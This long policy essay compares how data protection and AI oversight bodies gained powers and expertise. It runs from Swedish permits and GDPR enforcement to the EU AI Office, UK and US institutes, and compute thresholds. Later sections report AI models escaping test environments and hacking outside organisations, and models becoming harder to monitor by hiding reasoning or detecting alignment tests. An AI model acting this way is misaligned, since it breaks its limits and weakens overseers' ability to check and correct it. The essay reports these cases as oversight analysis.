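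Few regulators of a new technology have started with as much power as the board did. Under *The Data Act 1973*, as it stood in 1989, the board could enter any premises where computers processed data, demand documents and ban a file if nothing milder would protect privacy. People who kept a file without the required permission risked up to a year in prison, and a court could confiscate the file.

### A permit for every file

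The board soon received far more permit applications than legislators had expected. The Swedish Government's *Datainspektionen Kompetens* (2002), an official inquiry into the board's work, attributes this to the rapid spread of computers in the 1970s and a law that required permits for too many kinds of file. From the start, the board used a simplified procedure for less sensitive files. Applicants filled in a special form, and the board granted the permit on standard conditions without really examining the case. Even so, permits took up so much of its time that it had to neglect supervision.

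Legislators debated in 1973 whether every file should need a permit, and von Brunken (1979) wrote in *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden* that the need for amendments had become obvious. But the basic rules stayed the same until 1982. After that, most files needed only a licence, which the board issued once the keeper had notified it. The keeper paid an annual fee, and one licence could cover several files. Permits remained compulsory for files thought to be more sensitive.

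The number of licences grew from 8,500 in 1983 to more than 38,500 in 1990, or about 24% a year. Some of that growth may have come from organisations that had previously ignored the law. The board would still have had to double its staff roughly every three years to keep spending the same amount of time on each licence holder.

Permit applications kept rising and inspections fell after the reform, which was supposed to free the board to inspect more. It was hard to separate sensitive files from harmless ones, and some of the criteria had little to do with sensitivity. A company still needed a permit for a file on people who were not its customers, employees or members, or for information copied from another file without the consent of the people it described. A fairly ordinary mailing list could therefore require the full permit procedure.

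In 1988 the board questioned the whole system. It expected computers to become as common at work as telephones, and thought its advice to organisations already did more for privacy than the permits. Most of the bodies the government consulted broadly agreed. A further inquiry proposed a law built around supervision, but parliament did not pass one. Parliament later let the board write general rules for whole sectors and exempt files that followed them.

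Sweden abolished the permits only in October 1998, through a new law. The Swedish Government's bill for that law, *Personuppgiftslag* (1997), was written to implement an EU directive. Files already in use could stay under the old rules until the end of September 2001. This exemption had an end date, unlike those for existing power plants and chemicals.

Sweden is good evidence that a regulator cannot make up for thin staff with a power that creates more work for it. The Swedish board could enter any computer room but spent its time on paperwork. The FDA had a similar problem with medical devices, and both regulators responded by simplifying their reviews. Device companies then defended the FDA's simpler test. In Sweden, the regulator itself wanted to abandon permits a decade before they ended, and the inquiry names no industry that fought to keep them. The permit system seems to have lasted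 mainly because parliament was slow to replace it.

A few years of study before 1973 might have improved the drafting but might not have helped much with the forecast, because nobody could be sure how fast computers would spread. Legislators could have allowed for that uncertainty by letting the board decide from the start which files needed a permit.

### Fifty years of "personal data"

The definition of personal data, which these authorities regulate, has lasted much better than Sweden's permits. The Swedish Act defined it as "information concerning an individual". West Germany's federal law of 1977 referred to an identified or identifiable person, and a Council of Europe treaty adopted the same idea in 1981. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 covered "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person".

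The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept those words and added examples of what can identify someone, such as location data and online identifiers. The directive's drafters could draw on 25 years of experience in several countries by 1995. This fits the argument that good definitions come after expertise, although the main idea was in German law after only seven years.

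The wording is broad, so courts have had to decide how far it reaches. Internet providers assign computers addresses that often change. In 2016, in a case brought by the German politician Patrick Breyer, the EU's Court of Justice held that such an address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the user through the provider. A year later the court held that a candidate's answers in a written exam are personal data too.

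A broad definition of personal data protects people against uses of data that nobody has thought of yet. It also means a small authority may have to oversee nearly every organisation in its country. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned in 2018 that data protection could become a "law of everything".

### The Deloitte comments

The most important recent case, EDPS v SRB, began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It replaced their names with codes, a technique called pseudonymisation, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had not told them it would share their data.

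The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's lower court annulled the supervisor's decision. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB CJEU's contextual approach to pseudonymised data* explains that Deloitte had no realistic or lawful way to find out who had written the comments, and compares the lower court's reasoning with the Breyer ruling.

The higher court set that judgment aside in September 2025, but accepted part of its reasoning. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data may be anonymous, and therefore not personal data, to a recipient that cannot identify anyone. But the agency could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, so it should have told them who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

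Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to a research company. The records are still personal data for the hospital, but they are personal data for the company only if it could realistically work out who the patients are. The wording of the definition of personal data has not changed since 1995, but a company that receives coded data now has a much clearer argument that the law does not apply to it.

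### An attempt to rewrite the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this idea into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. Under the amendment, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the Commission's argument that the changes would give greater legal certainty and leave the core of the GDPR intact.

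Data protection authorities objected to the revised definition of personal data. In a joint opinion quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also opposed letting the Commission decide later when coded data stop being personal, because that would let it change the reach of the law.

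National governments had turned against the new definition by February 2026. In comments that governments submitted in March, published as *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed the existing definition as the Court of Justice had most recently interpreted it. Poland also wanted to keep the existing wording but was open to addressing the issue another way.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' joint position on 21 October. The position keeps the definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), while new wording elsewhere would clarify pseudonymisation and when someone counts as identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which it had not done by late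 October. In June, Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) described a draft by Parliament's civil liberties committee that would delete several of the proposed relaxations of the GDPR.

The definition has therefore survived so far because governments and regulators defended it against a specific alternative. They may be protecting rules they have spent decades learning to apply, as theories of entrenchment predict. But France's comment suggests another reason, that courts can adapt the old words without a new law. This would be hard to call lock-in unless most of the people involved thought the Commission's version was better.

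### Large fines and one lead authority

Before the GDPR, maximum fines varied by country and were usually trivial for a large company. The GDPR raised the limit for the most serious violations to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also requires governments to give their authorities enough people, money and equipment.

Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, received a record number of cases in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect. The authority was 45 years old, but most of its employees had joined that year, according to its *Årsredovisning 2018*.

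Ireland's Data Protection Commission grew even faster. Its annual budget rose from €1.7 million in 2013 to €11.7 million in 2018, when it had about 110 staff, and more than doubled over the next five years. This gives some support to the argument that legal duties bring money, although Ireland was also under pressure because so many technology companies had their European headquarters there. Shortages of people and money were still among the main complaints when the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff from authorities in all 27 EU countries for a report published in 2024.

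The GDPR also gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. That authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national authorities, settles the dispute. Other authorities can take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months, but otherwise have to wait.

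The rule spares companies from dealing with 27 regulators. It also made Ireland responsible for Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, among others.

### Complaints on the first day

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints arguing that Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp forced users to accept the use of their data. Google's Irish office did not yet control the processing in question, so the Google complaint had no lead authority and the French authority, CNIL, could decide it itself. The other three complaints went to the Irish authority.

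CNIL took eight months to fine Google, while the Irish authority took more than four and a half years to decide the complaints it received and fine Meta, which owns all three services. The other large cases below show a similar difference, though they are not a random sample.

| Authority | Subject | Began | Decision announced | Approximate length | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Google, personalised advertising | May 2018 | January 2019 | 8 months | €50 million |
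| France | Google, advertising cookies | March 2020 | December 2020 | 9 months | €100 million |
| Ireland | Facebook and Instagram, personalised advertising | May 2018 | January 2023 | 55 months | €390 million |
| Ireland | WhatsApp, information given to users | December 2018 | September 2021 | 33 months | €225 million |
| Ireland | Facebook, data transfers to the US | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 months | €1.2 billion |
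| Ireland | TikTok, data transfers to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | 44 months | €530 million |

France could bring the cookie case because cookies come under an older EU law that has no lead authority. The case was also simpler, since an investigator can see which cookies a website installs just by visiting it. The Irish cases involved harder legal questions and led to larger fines. The largest was about 1% of Meta's annual turnover, against a limit of 4%.

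The need to agree with other authorities explains only part of the delay. In the Facebook case, the Irish authority took about 40 months to send the others its draft decision, and the dispute that followed lasted about 15. The Irish authority had fewer staff than its French counterpart and much of the technology industry to oversee. Its investigators also had to follow careful national procedures, because companies with large legal budgets were likely to challenge any mistake in court.

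Some of the differences were about policy. The Irish draft would have let Facebook rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising, and the European board overruled it. For WhatsApp, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30–50 million, and the board's decision led to one of €225 million. The Irish authority proposed no fine for Facebook's transfers of data to the US, and the board required one. More investigators would not have changed the Irish authority's view of a suitable penalty.

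### Deadlines for the regulators

The EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 to speed up cross-border cases. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to send the other authorities a draft decision. The limit will be 12 months for simpler cases and up to 27 for the most complex. The regulation also sets common rules for accepting complaints and lets authorities settle some cases early. The lead authority must share its view of the main issues sooner, so that the others can object before it has spent years on an investigation.

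Most of these rules apply only from April 2027, nearly nine years after the GDPR took effect. With an extension, an authority could have 27 months to prepare a draft. The Irish draft on Facebook's advertising would have missed even that limit by more than a year.

The reform keeps the lead authority and adds procedures around it, much as Congress kept the FDA's equivalence test when it revised device review in 1990. It provides no new staff. Its deadlines apply to regulators, as the EPA's deadlines for chemical reviews do, so a company can usually continue the disputed practice if an authority is late.

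### Privacy law by precedent in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its main federal privacy regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to deal with unfair competition. In 1938 Congress also let it act against unfair or deceptive practices. From the late 1990s the FTC used this power to regulate online privacy, mostly by bringing and settling cases against individual companies. Lawyers study the settlements to learn what the commission will accept, so the settlements now work rather like precedents. This is another case of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

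A company deceives people if, for example, it promises not to share their data and then shares it. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can prove deception more easily, because it can compare what a company did with what it said, but it has fewer grounds for a deception case when a company promises very little.

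*Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence*, a legal essay, argues that building law case by case can close off policy options. New remedies may still rest on the old theory of harm. Algorithmic disgorgement, for example, requires a company to delete models it built with improperly obtained data. In 2021, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models on the grounds that the company had misled users, so the agency did not have to decide whether the technology itself was harmful.

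The essay argues that the FTC's long record of deception cases may have made its use of that power harder to change than its use of its power over unfairness. Political opposition limited its use of the unfairness power, so the FTC has fewer precedents to follow there and more room to change course. In 2023 it used this power to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The essay adds that recent moves of this kind depended on new leadership at the commission, so a later change of leadership could end them.

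This account of how early cases narrow later ones is plausible, but it is mostly an argument about legal reasoning. Examples of cases that officials considered and dropped because of earlier settlements would make it stronger. The FTC may also have preferred deception cases because they take fewer resources. In 2019 it had about 40 people working on privacy and data security, fewer than half as many as the whole Irish authority.

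That year the small American team won a $5 billion penalty from Facebook, about 16 months after announcing its investigation. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but Facebook had agreed to a privacy order in 2012, and the FTC could seek a penalty by accusing it of breaking that order. A strong power made up for thin staff here, but only because the FTC had a specific order to enforce and did not have to persuade 26 other regulators.

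### Order, money or the lead authority

The GDPR's slow start is hard to blame on the order in which Europe built its data protection authorities. Most had existed for decades when they gained the power to impose large fines, and their staff knew the definition of personal data well. The French and Irish authorities both existed before 1990 and received their new powers on the same day, but they produced very different results. Order was still a short-term problem in 2018, when the authorities gained their new powers before they had hired many of the people needed to use them.

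Money matters more, but budgets alone do not explain which cases were slow. Ireland's authority took 44 months over TikTok, in an investigation that began after its budget had grown more than tenfold. Luxembourg's much smaller authority, also acting as lead authority, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 in a case that took 38 months. This suggests that long delays are not peculiar to Ireland.

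The lead-authority rule is the explanation that best fits the pattern for the largest companies. It gave a few countries most of the difficult cases and prevented better-staffed authorities elsewhere from taking over when those countries fell behind. A company can also influence who regulates it by choosing where to put its headquarters. Google gave its Irish office control over European users' data in January 2019, and Ireland received later complaints like the one CNIL had just decided. The comparison with France is imperfect because CNIL was larger and its cases were easier.

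European governments adopted the lead-authority rule in 2016, after more than forty years of experience with data protection. It was a political choice that offered companies a single regulator and let each country keep its own authority. Its negotiators knew the subject well, and some authorities had warned them that the rule could concentrate cases in a few countries.

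## Have AI oversight bodies built in different orders turned out differently?

Under the GDPR, a company's choice of headquarters largely decides which country investigates it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, avoids this problem for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power most chatbots and AI agents. One central body, the European Commission's AI Office, enforces the rules for all of these models. The EU passed the law first and then began recruiting people who could enforce it.

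The United Kingdom hired experts first and still has no comparable law. The United States also began with experts, but gave them far less money and later changed their task. A few private evaluators work inside AI companies under contract, without legal powers. The oldest of these arrangements dates from 2023, so it is early to compare results, but the bodies already differ in what they can find out.

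### Hiring for a law that already exists

The AI Office opened in 2024 with well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It was slow to hire experts. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticized the office for having neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser after more than 100 days. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 staff, only about 30 of them working on the AI Act, and called for more than 200. By the following autumn the office had more than 125 people, but both senior posts were still empty.

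Transformer reported several obstacles to hiring at the EU's AI Office. The Commission hires only EU citizens and is under some pressure to balance nationalities. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn seven figures. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. These obstacles come from the EU's civil service, so they would also have slowed an office set up before the law, though an earlier start would have given it more time to overcome them.

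The European Commission's AI Office had planned to add 35 people by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160. In July 2026 it had 145, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The safety team had 38 people and the compliance team 34. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported a similar figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had earlier said the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

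People who favour granting powers first expect an agency's legal duties to bring it money. The AI Office offers some support for this. In November 2025 it planned to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Just before its new powers took effect, the Commission asked for 38 more posts to carry out "the new enforcement tasks". The Associated Press described the EU as already adding these staff (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*), but Soares notes that the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A request made two years after the law passed is weak evidence that duties bring staff in time to be useful.

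### A year of duties without penalties

Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. But the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026.

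During that year, the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. Most relevant developers signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, but Meta did not, and X accepted only the safety and security chapter. The weakness of this arrangement became obvious when Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm over its hacking abilities. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the model, but Virkkunen told a member of parliament that such access would become mandatory only in August.

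The European Commission can now demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission says that dialogue remains its "first tool of choice" and that in one important way "nothing changes in August".

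The EU's order falls between the two camps. The EU imposed duties to keep records and report early, as both camps recommend, and held back penalties for a year while the office hired. In that year the office couldn't build the team it wanted, but it learned which companies answered informal questions. When it sent its first formal requests, it left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

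### Late standards and late authorities

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but its rules for high-risk systems were delayed. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI built into products such as medical devices. The rules were originally due to apply to the first kind from August 2026 and to the second from August 2027. An amendment moved the first date to 2 December 2027 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*) and the second to 2 August 2028 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

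Companies had asked for a delay because the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were not ready. It looks as if legislators set a date before anyone had worked out the methods. But campaign groups argued in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards and was now using the lateness as a reason to postpone the law. The groups opposed any delay and are not neutral. If they are right, the EU's reliance on industry to write the standards gave companies influence over when the law would start as well as what it would require.

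National governments were late too. They had until August 2025 to set up a single contact point for market surveillance, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the European Commission they had done so, according to 高. National authorities will do most of the work on high-risk systems, and the Commission concedes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement depends on governments giving them enough resources. In November 2026 the Commission was still asking for comments on a draft form that some users of high-risk systems will have to fill in.

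Both sets of rules come from the same Act, so passing the law before building the expertise cannot explain why only one set was delayed. The rules for general-purpose models depended on one code of practice, one central enforcer and the cooperation of a few dozen companies, while those for high-risk systems depended on many standards, 27 governments and a very large number of companies, including European ones with influence at home. The New York Times, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), also blames fears about Europe's competitiveness for slowing the Act. Longer study before 2024 might have produced more realistic dates, but standards bodies may not have written the standards at all without a law that called for them.

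### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the office had asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

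By then the office had a much harder case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had led the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. However, Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act.

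The Commission found the two companies' voluntary documents inadequate and sent formal requests in October, according to 黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*. In a second round, it asked how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies had answered by 24 November. The Commission would not publish the number of incidents.

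This is modest evidence for granting powers early. A small team used them within weeks to ask questions left open by voluntary documents. But the companies had already disclosed the incidents, and outsiders cannot tell whether the answers revealed any danger the companies had kept quiet about. The office cannot easily check the answers either. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, researchers, campaigners and two MEPs point out that the strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computation a developer used and how its models scored on safety tests.

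On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not found either company in breach or fined anyone under the new powers.

### An exemption for testing

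The AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model's release, and the July incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly excludes such activity. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police testing itself, but that the Act could apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission could also treat the escapes as a failure to carry out the risk assessment that the Act requires.

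The exemption is the best example so far of an AI definition that may have aged badly. When legislators negotiated it, they could reasonably assume that an unreleased model would do little harm outside the lab. Engineers who worked with AI agents might have warned them, but agents were weak in 2023, and few engineers worried that one might break into another company's systems during a test. Legislators also had a political reason for the exemption, because they did not want to drive research out of Europe. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this would be an error of the second degree, one that nobody could easily have avoided at the time.

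What happens next will be better evidence about persistence. If the Commission's reading prevails, officials will have stretched old wording to fit a new danger, as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did. If companies win in court, the EU will have to amend the Act or leave dangerous testing largely outside it. American courts narrowed the EPA's powers over chemicals in a similar way, and Congress took 25 years to respond.

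Politics could also decide the matter. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. If the Commission drops the case, it might be because its legal argument is weak or because it wants to avoid a trade dispute, and it would probably give the same explanation either way.

### Experts without a law in the UK

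The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could act like a start-up. The institute could pay above normal civil service rates and recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Within three months it had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations. By August 2025 it had about 250 employees, 90 of them technical.

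The institute therefore had more than twice as many technical staff as the AI Office's whole safety team had a year later. This counts against the claim that governments always need many years to assemble competent staff. Money and flexible hiring rules helped a lot. Scientists may also have been easier to recruit because the institute had no rules to enforce, so they could spend all their time on research. Staff have moved in both directions, though. The AI Office hired a researcher from the UK institute, and at least two AI Office staff joined the institute in 2025.

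The institute has published much more detailed test results than the AI Office has. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reported that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The institute ran the tests with the models' safeguards off, which requires the developer's cooperation.

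The institute also measures things that the Commission can so far only ask about. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that models were becoming harder to monitor. In December the institute published its own experiments. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A then-unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside the test, so even a well-staffed evaluator may soon find its results harder to interpret.

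But the institute has no statutory powers and depends on agreements with developers for access. If it finds a serious danger, it can tell the developer, advise ministers and publish its findings, but it cannot delay a release or order a fix. When it concluded that its hacking results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" risk rating for the two models, OpenAI still decided how to respond.

The argument for building capacity first depends on the institute keeping its access and budget, and it has kept both for three years. Legislators have not yet acted on its findings, but the most alarming ones are only days or months old. British governments with a majority can legislate quickly, so the lack of a law probably reflects a choice by ministers more than a missed chance to pass one.

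### A change of purpose in the US

The US government set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with an initial budget of $10 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *EU AI Office*, an online reference page. It soon hired Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, as head of AI safety. Like its British counterpart, it had expertise but no power to compel companies, and relied on agreements with them to test their models.

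The British institute began with the equivalent of about $135 million, more than 13 times as much. Winter and Bullock still put the gap at about tenfold in 2026. This is close to the comparison the political view calls for, because the two countries built similar bodies in the same order and in the same year but funded them very differently. The British institute has been able to hire far more people and build elaborate tests, such as its simulated company networks. Differences in government support explain this better than build-out order can.

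The American body also shows how easily an administration can change a regulator that has no basis in law. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and put more weight on national security and on helping American companies compete. It did not need Congress's permission for these changes. CAISI and its model testing nevertheless survived a change of president. Its expertise was apparently useful to an administration that wanted much less regulation than the one that founded it.

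President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. An executive order can redirect CAISI quickly, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly, and only Congress can give an agency new power to fine companies. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

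The Hugging Face break-in also led US lawmakers to propose requiring developers to be able to shut down a model that poses a severe risk. Under Kingdon's theory, most proposals like this are likely to fail once attention moves on. If Congress passes one, whoever has to apply it could use CAISI's three years of testing, as people who favour building capacity first hope.

### Evaluators with a contract

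Private evaluators can gain access faster than legislatures can grant it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

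OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or work internally. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fairly describes their daily access, but a bank examiner's access comes from the law, and a bank cannot end it. An AI company that disliked an evaluator's reports could decline to renew the agreement, so evaluators might soften their conclusions to keep their access, even if nobody asked them to. Boeing's representatives felt this pressure more strongly because Boeing employed them. METR employs its own staff and works with competing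 companies, so losing one agreement would not end its work.

Redaction can also be legitimate, because a report may contain trade secrets or enough detail about a weakness to help an attacker. However, outsiders cannot judge whether a redaction is narrow without seeing what it covers. A public body with a right to read the full text could check this without publishing the text, but neither contract alone provides such a body.

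The two announcements came shortly after the AI Office asked developers how much access they gave outside evaluators, so the Office's powers may have helped evaluators get that access. But the summer's incidents may have been enough to prompt the announcements, and both companies could see without a regulator that customers and governments were worried.

### What four cases can show

By December 2026 these arrangements had given overseers different kinds of knowledge. The AI Office could compel answers but had trouble checking them. The UK institute could test models itself, but only those that developers chose to share. Private evaluators inside the companies could see how staff worked as well as what models did, though their agreements were only weeks old. These differences follow from each body's current powers and resources. If the AI Office built strong laboratories and the British parliament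 gave the UK institute legal powers, the differences would disappear, and the original order would have had only a temporary effect.

In July 2026 the AI Office's safety team was slightly larger than its compliance team, and most of the safety staff were technical. This is some evidence against the prediction that early powers fill a regulator with lawyers, which implies that the Office would have hired mainly for compliance. Lawyers could still become dominant later, as they did at NHTSA, where engineers were influential at first and lawyers took control only after about a decade.

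Four months is also too short to judge the office's enforcement. If it uncovered one serious hidden violation a year on average, at random times, the chance of finding none in its first four months would be *e*^(−1/3), or about 72%. In that case, it would so far look the same as an office that would never find any. The French data protection authority took eight months to reach its first large GDPR fine, and the Irish one took years.

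Waiting longer will not solve the problem of having so few cases. Suppose two of four bodies hire experts first, and in ten years those two have the best records. If luck alone set the ranking, they would still take the top two places one time in six, because there are six equally likely pairs. The real bodies also differ in money, hiring rules, political support and how close they are to the companies. Most of the leading developers are American, so the bodies in Brussels and London regulate or test firms whose home government may object.

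The bodies also influence one another. The AI Office has hired from the UK institute, companies apply the EU's code of practice to models they sell elsewhere, and any government could use METR's findings. If the EU does better because British scientists have already worked out how to test for hacking, comparing the EU with the UK would understate the value of building expertise first.

### Signs of divergence

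Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for strong enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The FDA's history gives some reason to believe this, since its early shortcuts for reviewing devices later became law. A few records would show whether something similar is happening to AI oversight:

- **How the AI Office learns things.** It has the power to evaluate models itself. If it is still relying mainly on dialogue and written answers in 2029, after the budget for more engineers has arrived, its early shortage will have left a habit.
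- **Who it hires.** The safety and compliance teams stood at 38 and 34 in July 2026. A steady shift towards compliance, especially after defeats in court, would support the prediction that early powers crowd out technical staff.
- **What happens to the testing exemption.** If the Commission abandons a case because of the wording, and companies then defend the exemption by pointing to research practices they have built around it, the early definition will have become entrenched.
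- **Whether access survives bad news.** The UK institute and the private evaluators will eventually publish something that costs a developer money or delays a product. The next model that developer releases will show whether they still get in early, and with the same freedom to publish.
- **How long a danger lasts after someone finds it.** Where a public body and a private evaluator examine the same model, researchers could compare the dates on which each reported a problem and the date on which the developer fixed it. If the UK institute finds problems first but developers fix them only after the AI Office asks, powers and expertise are both doing work that the other cannot.

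Any comparison should record budgets alongside all of these, because a British spending cut or a large new grant to CAISI could change the results within a year. Without the figures, readers could easily attribute that change to the order in which each government built its oversight body.

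## Are early definitions of a frontier AI model already fixed?

The EU's exemption for testing is early wording that may have aged badly. American lawmakers, too, have settled on early wording, in their definition of frontier models, the AI models among the most capable of their time. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train it. Policy researchers call such a limit a compute threshold because it measures computation rather than capability.

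The number dates only from October 2023, so it is too early to tell whether it will last as long as the FDA's equivalence test. But it has already lasted longer than the executive order that introduced it.

### A stopgap that spread

President Biden's order required developers to tell the government about the training, security and safety testing of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had used that much computation. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The order would therefore first apply to the next generation of models.

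The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models had to report and to update the definition regularly. The 10^26 threshold applied only until the secretary issued the first definition. When the Commerce Department proposed a lasting rule in September 2024, it kept 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

California's legislature used the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and again in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum found the same threshold in New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released in June 2026. In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI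 oversight bill introduced in House*).

The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The earlier order used the same words, and legislators of both parties kept using it as a template after Trump revoked it.

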